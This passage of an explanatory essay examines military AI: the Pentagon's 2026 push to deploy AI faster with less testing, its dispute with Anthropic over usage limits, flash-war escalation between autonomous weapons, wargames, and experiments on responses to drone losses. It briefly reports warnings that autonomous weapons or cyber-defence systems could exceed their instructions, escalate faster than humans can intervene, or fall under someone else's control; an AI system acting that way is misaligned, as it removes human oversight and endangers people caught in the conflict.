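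The cap on autonomy has a similar weakness. It requires a person to approve each action on both sides, which removes much of the leader's advantage in quality, and the rising nation usually wins the contest in numbers that remains. The simulation does show that human control is expensive if it takes a lot of staff. Software that let one operator supervise fifty boats would reduce that expense, but would also leave the operator much less time to understand each boat.

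### What the Pentagon and China have done

Hegseth told senior leaders in a 9 January memo setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, though he doesn't define the term.

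In a memo, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with rules on contracting and hiring. He ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement that isn't set by law. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out how a model behaves against an opponent trying to fool it. Officials have to report monthly on how fast they deploy AI, but the memo contains no matching measure of errors or accidents.

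This repeats the reasoning of the race models almost word for word. But it is a statement of priorities, and doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test on a particular weapon. Hegseth also called for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. These experiments may well reveal everyday faults faster than a slow formal programme would. They are much less likely to reveal a fault that appears only in a crisis with China, because the operators won't have been in one.

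Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office (DOT&E) from 94 staff to about 45 in May 2025. The office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. He said the cut was mainly to save money and reduce duplicated work, so it is weaker evidence that rivalry leads states to cut testing. The armed services still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders now check the results. The congressional auditors who surveyed the Pentagon's AI projects also found that staff didn't always follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI.

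Outsiders know much less about Chinese testing. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. Chinese defence experts doubted that their military's AI was trustworthy enough, and saw weaknesses in its data and testing. Such doubts could make commanders slower to hand decisions to machines, but they could also mean that the systems China does field are poorly tested. Journal articles aren't enough to tell which, and China has published no equivalent of Hegseth's memo to compare them with.

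### Weapons that work

In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the Armstrong model, a reader objected that teams need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. This objection is even stronger for armies, because a drone that chases decoys or attacks its own side loses battles. An army that skips tests may soon suffer for it. Commanders also spend their careers learning to control when and where their forces fire, and few would welcome a weapon that could start a fight they didn't want. The American military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in its 2026 war with Iran but said publicly that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

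This is a good reason to doubt that either side will cut safety to anything like zero. But it protects best against faults that hurt the weapon's owner early and often. A patrol boat that fires on anything approaching bow-first within a kilometre might hit its target every time and pass every test of accuracy, and still start a war. The rival would bear part of the cost of that war, which gives the owner too little reason to prevent it. Commanders' dislike of losing control may also fade if they believe that the enemy's machines will fire before they can reply. (Horowitz makes a similar argument about governments that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.)

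### "If we hold back, they will not"

People who want fewer limits often argue that restraint by one side is pointless because the other side won't copy it. For this to justify fielding a less-tested or less-controlled weapon, four things have to be true:

- The rival will build the weapon whatever we do.
- The weapon will give it a serious advantage over forces with stricter limits.
- That advantage would do more harm than the accidents and escalation that come from hurrying.
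- There is no middle course, such as better defences, longer testing or an agreement.

The most plausible claim is that the rival will go ahead. Russia has reportedly used a fully autonomous drone in Ukraine, and China has paraded uncrewed combat aircraft. But a rival that would build some weapons regardless may also build more, or test them less, because it fears ours. Richardson's equations treat these separately, as grievance and reaction, and only the grievance part is beyond our influence.

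A state can also be right that its rival won't hold back but wrong to conclude that it must do the same. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing a treaty banning them in 1972. But the United States still had its nuclear deterrent and suffered no obvious military loss, while anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

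Autonomous weapons are more useful in battle than anthrax, so the claim about advantage is stronger for them, though its strength depends on the weapon. Where jamming cuts the radio link, a drone that can finish its attack alone has a large advantage over one that can't. Waiting for a person's approval might also take too long when a ship faces a swarm of incoming missiles. But requiring approval has almost no disadvantage in a strike on a fixed target that planners have studied for a week, so the need for speed against a swarm doesn't justify dropping approval for that strike.

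Hegseth's memo gives no evidence for its comparison of harms. Nobody can measure the chance that a rushed weapon starts a war with China, or how many battles would be lost because of an extra year of testing. The race models suggest that a state will accept a very high risk of disaster to prevent its rival from leading if it regards that lead as almost as bad as the disaster, but not if its enmity is only moderate. For two nuclear powers, losing a lead in drones is surely much better than a nuclear war. That makes it hard to defend a large increase in the risk of escalation, though not a small increase in ordinary malfunctions.

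The argument's greatest weakness is that states can hold back in part. A state can develop an autonomous weapon without fielding it, or field it only for defence at sea. It can also bargain with its rival. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, found that rivals can sometimes keep a pact without outside enforcement if the weaker one gives up a dangerous technology and the stronger one shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal would be very difficult between Washington and Beijing, which are restricting each other's access to technology.

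### The Anthropic dispute

A dispute over limits of this kind broke out inside the United States in 2026, between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024. By Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

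Hegseth's January memo then required "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

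Anthropic and the US government both made arguments about reliability. Anthropic argues that AI models are not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. The Justice Department replied that the company's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation, and the Pentagon holds that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.

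If so, the Pentagon was fighting to keep the decision for itself, and the dispute doesn't show that it was about to let Claude control a weapon. The decision still matters, because "lawful" is a loose limit. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons. The main restriction is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which a defence secretary can change as long as he notifies Congress within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A clause in a supplier's contract is one of the few limits that a secretary can't change alone.

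The Pentagon and Anthropic still disagree about which uses Anthropic refused to allow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The appeals court's opinion mentions only the two prohibitions that Anthropic describes.

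Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts split over them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that it had punished Anthropic for its speech and called the evidence behind its actions "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter, because the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would build restrictions into future versions of Claude.

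That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case.

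The dispute can't show whether China would respond to American restraint, because the United States didn't show any. It does suggest that restraint by a single company may have limited effect. The Pentagon went on using Claude to support its operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, and it can look for other suppliers. Similarly, after employee protests in 2018, Google didn't renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and other contractors carried on the work. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

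A company that refuses a government's demands can still delay it or force it to defend its plans in public, but the appeals court's ruling has made refusing riskier. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

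## How could opposing autonomous weapons escalate an incident?

An autonomous weapon may mistake a harmless act for an attack and fire. If the target is also autonomous, it may fire back before anyone on either side knows what has happened. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term *flash war* for a spiral of such attacks that is too fast for people to stop. No known war has started this way. Machines could plausibly have a short, violent exchange, but it is harder to see how that would become a long war unless leaders chose to continue it.

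### From a swerve to a firefight

In the patrol-boat example, boat A swerves to avoid a net and ends up pointing at boat B. If both boats had crews, somebody might see the net or radio to ask what was going on, but boat A has nobody aboard to answer. According to Breaking Defense, a scholar at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, considers the current rules for encounters at sea and in the air inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to uncrewed vehicles.

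Boat B's software now has to classify the swerve. Its owner could have set it to wait for strong evidence of an attack, but then a real attack might sink the boat. If it reacts to weak evidence, it will sometimes fire when there is no attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) list cues it could mistake for an attack, such as sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side or a simple malfunction. They argue that when swarms of armed drones face each other at close range, the software would have a split second to evade or counter-attack.

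Even a very rare error like this can happen if there are enough chances for it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre (2016) notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The failure rate per chance was tiny, but these two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements. Two navies whose uncrewed boats meet every day would also give their software many chances to make an error.

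Boat B fires, and boat A's software correctly identifies the attack and fires back. Each boat is now under attack, and every new sensor reading confirms it. The only error was boat B's first classification, and nothing that happens afterwards will correct it.

The alarm then spreads to any systems linked to the boats. In a fictional scenario published by the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2018), China has connected its logistics, cyber, space and energy systems to an AI command system that can raise their readiness by itself. A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel and sinks it, and ten minutes later an American carrier group enters the area. None of the linked systems is a weapon, but an American commander who saw them all preparing at once might think a war was starting.

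People try to understand the incident only after the boats have acted. Boat A's owner sees an unprovoked attack, while boat B's owner sees a successful defence against one. Each owner has a log that supports their view, and it's possible that neither log records the net.

### Why two good systems can fail together

Each owner can test its own boat thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Boat B responds as designed to something rushing at it, and boat A to being shot at. The failure comes from the interaction between the two boats, which neither side has ever tested.

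As Scharre points out, competitors rarely share their algorithms, because a rival can exploit a system whose behaviour it can predict. If boat A's owner knew exactly what makes boat B fire, it could go right up to that limit without crossing it, or trick boat B into shooting at an innocent ship. Secrecy helps protect each boat from such tricks, but it also means neither owner knows how the boats will behave together.

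Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can test or train for encounters between opposing autonomous weapons beforehand, or foresee every outcome. Complete testing is impossible, but engineers can still test their software against many guessed versions of the rival's, which would reveal some dangerous combinations and miss others.

### Forty-five replies before the first human decision

Suppose Boat B opens with a burst of 10 rounds, the boats then take turns to reply, with one reply every 2 seconds, and a duty officer needs 90 seconds to judge the situation. The boats would fire 45 replies before the first human decision.

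What those 45 replies amount to depends on whether each is stronger or weaker than the one before. If each reply is *r* times as large as the last, then:

rounds in reply *n* = 10 × *r*ⁿ

| Ratio of each reply to the last (*r*) | Rounds in the 45th reply | Total fired in 90 seconds with unlimited ammunition | With 1,000 rounds per boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | about 46 | Firing stops after 20 seconds |
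| 1.0 | 10 | 460 | Boats still firing at 90 seconds |
| 1.2 | about 36,600 | about 219,000 | Both boats empty after 40 seconds |

(A burst of less than one round counts as no shot.)

At 0.8, the firing has stopped by the time the officer arrives, and the damage is a few bullet holes. At 1.2, it has stopped only because both boats have run out of ammunition.

The two boats can use different ratios, and whether the exchange grows depends on the product of the two, much as with the reaction numbers in Richardson's equations. If boat A replies at 1.2 and boat B at 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the exchange slowly shrinks. If boat A replies at 1.3 instead, the product is 1.04 and the exchange grows. Boat B's owner knows that its own boat is restrained, but can't tell whether it is restrained enough to keep the exchange from growing without knowing boat A's ratio.

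Altmann and Sauer use the example of two booksellers' pricing programs that escalated in this way on Amazon, where the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million in April 2011. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed it, worked out that one program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's, so both prices kept rising. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

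Even two boats designed for restraint can escalate if they overestimate the fire they are replying to. Suppose both owners choose a ratio of 0.8, but each boat's sensors overestimate incoming fire by half. Each reply is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the burst that provoked it. The exchange escalates as in the bottom row of the table, even though both owners believe their boats will calm things down.

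Ammunition caps the exchange, as would a gun's maximum rate of fire or a hit that sinks one of the boats. Linking more boats raises the cap. If each side has 10,000 rounds spread over ten boats, the exchange at 1.2 lasts 66 seconds and uses ten times as much ammunition, and the officer is still too late. Slower replies make a much bigger difference, since at one every 30 seconds only three would come before the officer's decision. (A forced delay is one of several remedies available to designers.)

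Real weapons don't follow a constant ratio. A boat might fire its gun twice and then launch a missile, and the other side might care far more about the missile than about any number of bullets. The example therefore can't predict how a real fight would go, but it can show why a small difference in design or perception matters so much over 45 replies.

### The flash crash

The usual real-world comparison is with stock markets. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 10 per cent, most of it within minutes. Staff of two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated the crash. Their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traced it to a program that was selling a fund's E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

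The fund's program set its selling speed by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished the sale in 20 minutes, though it would normally have taken hours.

An automatic pause in trading ended the fall. At 2:45 p.m. and 28 seconds, the Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter or cancel orders during the pause, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). Prices then steadied and began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program went on selling until 2:51, so interrupting the trading between the programs was enough for prices to recover,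 without anyone fixing the program that had started the trouble.

Regulators soon added a similar brake for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five. Small crashes still happen, and Scharre notes that such brakes halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

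The inquiry's explanation is disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and an official at one of the regulators said the trader was significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders behind the crash. If so, the crash was partly caused by someone exploiting other people's software, and a military rival would have strong reason to try the same.

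The comparison with automated trading fails most seriously because no one can halt both sides in a war. An exchange can halt every trader at once, so nobody loses by stopping. In war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A navy can halt only its own boats, leaving them exposed to an enemy that is still firing. The loss of ships and sailors is also permanent, whereas prices can recover within minutes. The comparison also exaggerates the danger in one way, because a trading program can reach the whole market instantly and place orders indefinitely, while a boat can shoot only at what is in range.

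### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND's researchers played out a conflict between autonomous forces for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In their future scenario, China is the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and everyone has AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, gives a move-by-move account:

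1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. It has little effect, because the carrier isn't very modern.
2. Japan and the United States hold large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China just watches.
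3. On the advice of its AI, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side can't see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
4. China turns to unrestricted submarine operations and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States send forces to hunt the submarines. China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States decide that this is unacceptable and sink a crewed Chinese submarine. These are the first deaths.
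7. China fires missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdraw and China declares victory.

The game ended there, though the American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

One of RAND's main findings was that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Huh Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways that people didn't expect and couldn't manage. The foundation's account better supports the claim that people didn't expect the escalation than the claim that they couldn't manage it. It doesn't identify a moment when speed was decisive, and the step that killed people was a deliberate human decision. The clearest misunderstandings also developed slowly. The American side had plenty of time to think about the one-ship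 blockade and still couldn't make sense of it. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was fairly safe, a belief that experiments on drone losses have since tested.

Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. Setting a ship to fire without waiting for permission can show a rival that nobody aboard will hesitate. But the signal works only if the rival knows about the setting, which it can't see from outside, and believes it won't change. The setting also makes an accident more likely, so a government that used it as a signal would be accepting that risk even though the rival might not get the message.

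According to the foundation, RAND's analysts traced the escalation partly to how each side divided roles between people and machines. Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and put machines at risk. China relied on AI for many decisions, while people crewed its submarine. The analysts judged China's arrangement more dangerous because machines could make unforeseen moves and any response was likely to kill someone. But the more cautious arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which decided when to escalate.

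All this comes from one exploratory game, and other players might have acted differently. The weapons were also imaginary, so the game could show how people respond to what they think autonomous weapons will do, but not how real software on the two sides would interact.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled study from 2023, with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. They managed a crisis with a fictional nuclear rival whose moves the researchers had scripted. Only one group, chosen at random, knew how much AI the rival used. In the first round, the groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference, and most players combined diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures.

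CSIS concludes that AI isn't inherently escalatory, and criticizes claims about flash wars for never having been properly tested. Its own study didn't test them either, because people made all the choices and no machine ever fired at another. With 29 players, it could also easily have missed a moderate effect. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that experienced officials don't abandon diplomacy just because they are unsure about a rival's software.

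### The temptation to fire first

Shooting could start by mistake, but Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons would also make deliberate first strikes more attractive. The weapons put no crews at risk and can be cheap, and a swarm that attacks from many directions is hard to stop. Altmann and Sauer argue that none of these advantages would change much alone, but that together they give a strong reason to attack first. They want a legally binding ban, though they concede that the escalation they describe wouldn't arise against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

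RAND researcher Burgess Laird applies similar reasoning to the United States and Russia in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A state that expects an attack at machine speed may strike first for fear of being left too weak to retaliate. Once a war has started, fear of losing it within hours could push leaders to use nuclear weapons. Events could also move faster than governments can exchange messages or look for a way out. Laird points out that acting faster than a country like Iraq or Serbia can decide is very different from doing so against a nuclear power, whose leaders need time to back down.

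Laird also worries about attacks that the two sides could interpret differently. In a hypothetical war around 2030, NATO is trying to expel a Russian force from the Baltics and sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO sees this as part of a conventional campaign. But Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the networks under attack, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could. This could happen even if Russia had no autonomous weapons.

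Laird's last argument, and the most specific to machines, is that autonomous weapons could misread an opponent's signals. If one side slows its attacks to signal that it wants to talk, software programmed to exploit every tactical opening could respond by attacking harder. It could also mistake a show of resolve for preparation for an imminent strike. People misread such signals too, as the Chinese and American governments did in Korea in 1950. But a commander can at least wonder whether a lull is deliberate, while software will account for that possibility only if its designers anticipated it.

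Part of Laird's 2020 analysis is out of date. Laird expected Russia to rely on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles rather than try to match American autonomous weapons. Russia has since used autonomous weapons in Ukraine, which makes a direct clash between two autonomous forces in Europe more plausible. This does not affect Laird's argument about Kaliningrad.

### What would slow the fighting down?

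Unlike trading software, physical weapons run out of ammunition and take time to reach their targets. Two boats a few hundred metres apart might well exchange fire every couple of seconds. At 50 kilometres, a missile flying at 300 metres a second takes nearly three minutes to arrive, which is longer than the duty officer needs. But the delay helps only if the other side waits for the missile to hit. If its software fires back as soon as it detects a launch, both sides could have dozens of missiles in the air before the first one lands.

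A local fight also doesn't have to become a war. Once the boats are sunk or out of ammunition, somebody has to decide whether to send more, and truly inadvertent wars have been rare. These are the best reasons to doubt that machines could start a major war by themselves. Leaders might still escalate, though, because they would have to decide quickly, with two contradictory logs, after an exchange that might have killed people on nearby ships.

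Leaders can order their own forces to stop, if the order gets through. In 2003 the Patriots' operators regained control once they realised that something was wrong. Scharre argues that this limited the mistaken shootdowns to two, whereas a fully autonomous battery might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Even so, the day after the first shootdown, an American F-16 pilot fired on and destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet. Nobody died, and the jet and radar belonged to the same military, which could sort the matter out afterwards. Rivals would have to do so over jammed radio links, and whichever side stopped first would be taking a risk.

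Another objection is that automatic defences are nothing new and haven't started a war. BAKS, Germany's federal academy for security policy, points out that some defensive weapons have long been able to select and engage targets by themselves, and hardly anybody noticed. But most of them are fixed in place or mounted on ships, and they shoot at incoming missiles or shells. Destroying a missile in flight doesn't damage the ship that launched it, so that ship's software has no attack to respond to. (In the patrol-boat example, the ratio would be zero.) China's calm response to the autonomous missile defences in RAND's game fits this pattern.

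The good record of those systems is therefore weak evidence about weapons that move around and attack launchers, vehicles or crews. Altmann and Sauer note that the distinction is already becoming less clear, because some advanced defences automatically target the source of incoming fire. A single software setting could determine whether a system shoots down a shell or fires on the gun that launched it.

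According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), autonomous systems could make nuclear escalation less likely by giving countries more time. For example, if an uncrewed boat spots a rival's fleet a day earlier, its government has another day to think. Militaries could instead use the time to attack faster, so whether leaders get it depends on what militaries use the software for.

### Automated cyber defence

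Cyber defence has the fewest physical limits to slow escalation, because software doesn't run out of ammunition and distance hardly delays it. Militaries are also more willing to automate cyber defence than killing. Bob Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where things move faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's analysis, a defender has little choice but to automate if the attacker's software runs at machine speed, since waiting for a person's approval would cause a critical delay.

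One country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understands what happened. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai describes this scenario in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang wants a military hotline for such incidents.

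Automatic cyber defences can escalate an incident when they strike back at the apparent source of an attack. Blocking traffic or disconnecting a computer on the defender's own network doesn't carry the same danger because it leaves the rival's systems alone, much like shooting down an incoming missile. Suppose one country's program disables a foreign server that has been probing its networks, and the server also handles the rival's military supplies. The rival's software detects the damage and disables something in return. Attackers often work through hijacked computers in other countries, so a counter-attack could also hit a hospital in an uninvolved country.

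Some things still limit escalation. A counter-attack needs a way into the target, which can take weeks to find, though AI that finds software flaws quickly would shorten this. Victims can often use backups to restore what they lost. States have also traded cyber operations for years without starting a war between major powers. But people chose most of the targets in those operations and had time to consider the reply, so this record is only modest evidence about automated systems that retaliate against each other.

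The intent behind a cyberattack is also hard to judge. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. If the system interfered with a nuclear command network, the American or Chinese government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

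## Do states retaliate less when only machines are lost?

When an uncrewed patrol boat is sunk, its owner has less reason to retaliate than if a crew had died. But the owner may also have sent the boat into disputed water only because nobody was aboard. Uncrewed systems could therefore lead to more clashes while making each one easier to contain. Experiments and real incidents provide fairly good evidence that these clashes are easier to contain. It is plausible that they would also be more frequent, but this is much harder to test.

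### The argument that autonomous weapons make war cheap

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will meet basic standards of military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They think the weapons would still make the world more dangerous, for these reasons:

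- Autonomous weapons will replace soldiers in many combat roles, so a state that attacks will lose fewer of its own people.
- With fewer deaths, leaders will pay a lower political price at home for going to war.
- Leaders will therefore start limited conflicts more often, including against peers.
- Any limited conflict may grow, so more of them will mean more chances of a wider war.

If this is right, more capable weapons make the problem worse because they can replace more soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to keep a meaningful number of people on the battlefield and never to field combat units made up only of machines.

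So far, machines have replaced people only in part. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, 47 American drones and 34 crewed American planes or helicopters had been lost or badly damaged by October, according to a congressional count in the Russian magazine Profile's *Иран заявил об уничтожении американского дрона*. Keeping people out of danger would be even harder in a war between near-peers, because each side could fire missiles at the ports and air bases that the other's machines depend on.

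The evidence on domestic politics is mixed. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) cites studies in which American presidents, officials and voters were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation finished in 2023, found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention, and that moral arguments had the most influence. The two findings are compatible, since people may prefer sending a drone to sending a pilot on a given mission without supporting the mission more.

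The dissertation also models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of winning, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising the political rewards. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would only slightly strengthen a state's reasons for using force. The United States could offset them by improving its own chances of winning and mobilising more cheaply, which would make its promise to defend the third country more believable.

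Fear of losing soldiers is also only one of the things that deter leaders from war. An invasion of Taiwan would put China's trade, its navy and possibly its cities at risk even if the first wave of ships were uncrewed. The argument that states will fight more readily when only machines are lost therefore applies much better to a skirmish, or an attack on a weak country, than to a planned war against a nuclear power. But even a skirmish may escalate. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), by Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, describes Chinese officials' fears that states would be readier to attack with AI systems because no lives were at risk, and that an incident could escalate through misperception because nobody had agreed on norms for such systems.

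### What American officers did after losing a drone

The danger of a skirmish depends partly on how governments react to losing a machine. Lin-Greenberg tested this by asking 28 people with military experience to plan the American response to a shootdown. In the scenario, Dakastan, a US ally, has a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace.

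Lin-Greenberg randomly split the players into seven teams. He told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

| What the teams did or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
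| Planned a mission to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Seven teams is a small sample, but the split on strikes is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have struck regardless of what they lost, the probability that all three would be in the crewed group by chance was 1 in 35. The MC-12 also costs about four times as much as a Predator, but the teams that lost one discussed the deaths and never mentioned the cost.

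The drone teams joked about their loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still thought doing nothing would invite more attacks. One team moved its flights away from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn the shootdown. Another planned a show of force. A third threatened sanctions, said it would strike if Katunia shot down another drone, and decided to send fighter jets to escort future drones. Escorts would put pilots back within range of the missiles, so the next shootdown could easily kill someone.

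Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers in a survey. Their options ranged from no action, through a diplomatic protest, sanctions and a show of force, to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so the difference was not only a reaction to a death.

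These results may exaggerate the difference, because the players were military planners, not the elected leaders who make the final decision. US presidents have sometimes held back even after a crewed aircraft was shot down. John F. Kennedy didn't strike when a Soviet missile killed an American pilot over Cuba in 1962. Richard Nixon sent a large force towards North Korea after it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, but he didn't attack.

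The scenario also left out much of what makes a near-peer dangerous. Katunia's moves were scripted, so it couldn't respond to an American strike, and the players knew that Predators were old and fairly cheap. Lin-Greenberg expects states to show less restraint if repeated losses weaken their forces, and to reach that point sooner if they have few drones. All his players were American, so Chinese or Russian officers might react differently.

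Newer experiments have mostly measured whether people approve of autonomous weapons rather than how they react to losing one. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support was highest in China, but information about targeting risks affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

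### More clashes, each easier to contain

Lin-Greenberg's results don't refute the argument that leaders use force more readily when none of their own people are in danger, because the results concern a later stage of a crisis. In his more recent work, which Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* summarises, he accepts both this effect and that leaders retaliate less when they lose only a machine. He expects conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense.

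Whether that is safer overall depends on the size of each effect. Suppose two navies with crewed boats have 10 clashes in a decade, and each clash has a 3 per cent chance of growing into a war. The chance of at least one war is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. Now suppose that removing the crews cuts the risk per clash to 1 per cent:

| Boats | Clashes in a decade | Risk of war per clash | Risk of at least one war |
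|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 10 | 3% | 26% |
| Uncrewed | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| Uncrewed | 40 | 1% | 33% |

With these invented numbers, removing the crews makes war less likely if the number of clashes doubles, but more likely if it quadruples. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers. Experiments like Lin-Greenberg's give some idea of how the risk per clash changes, but not of how many more clashes there would be.

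The side that shoots may cause some of the extra clashes, because a government that expects no retaliation for destroying a drone has less reason to hold its fire. Lin-Greenberg found this effect in a separate wargame. A series of shootdowns that each seem safe could end with one that the drone's owner won't tolerate.

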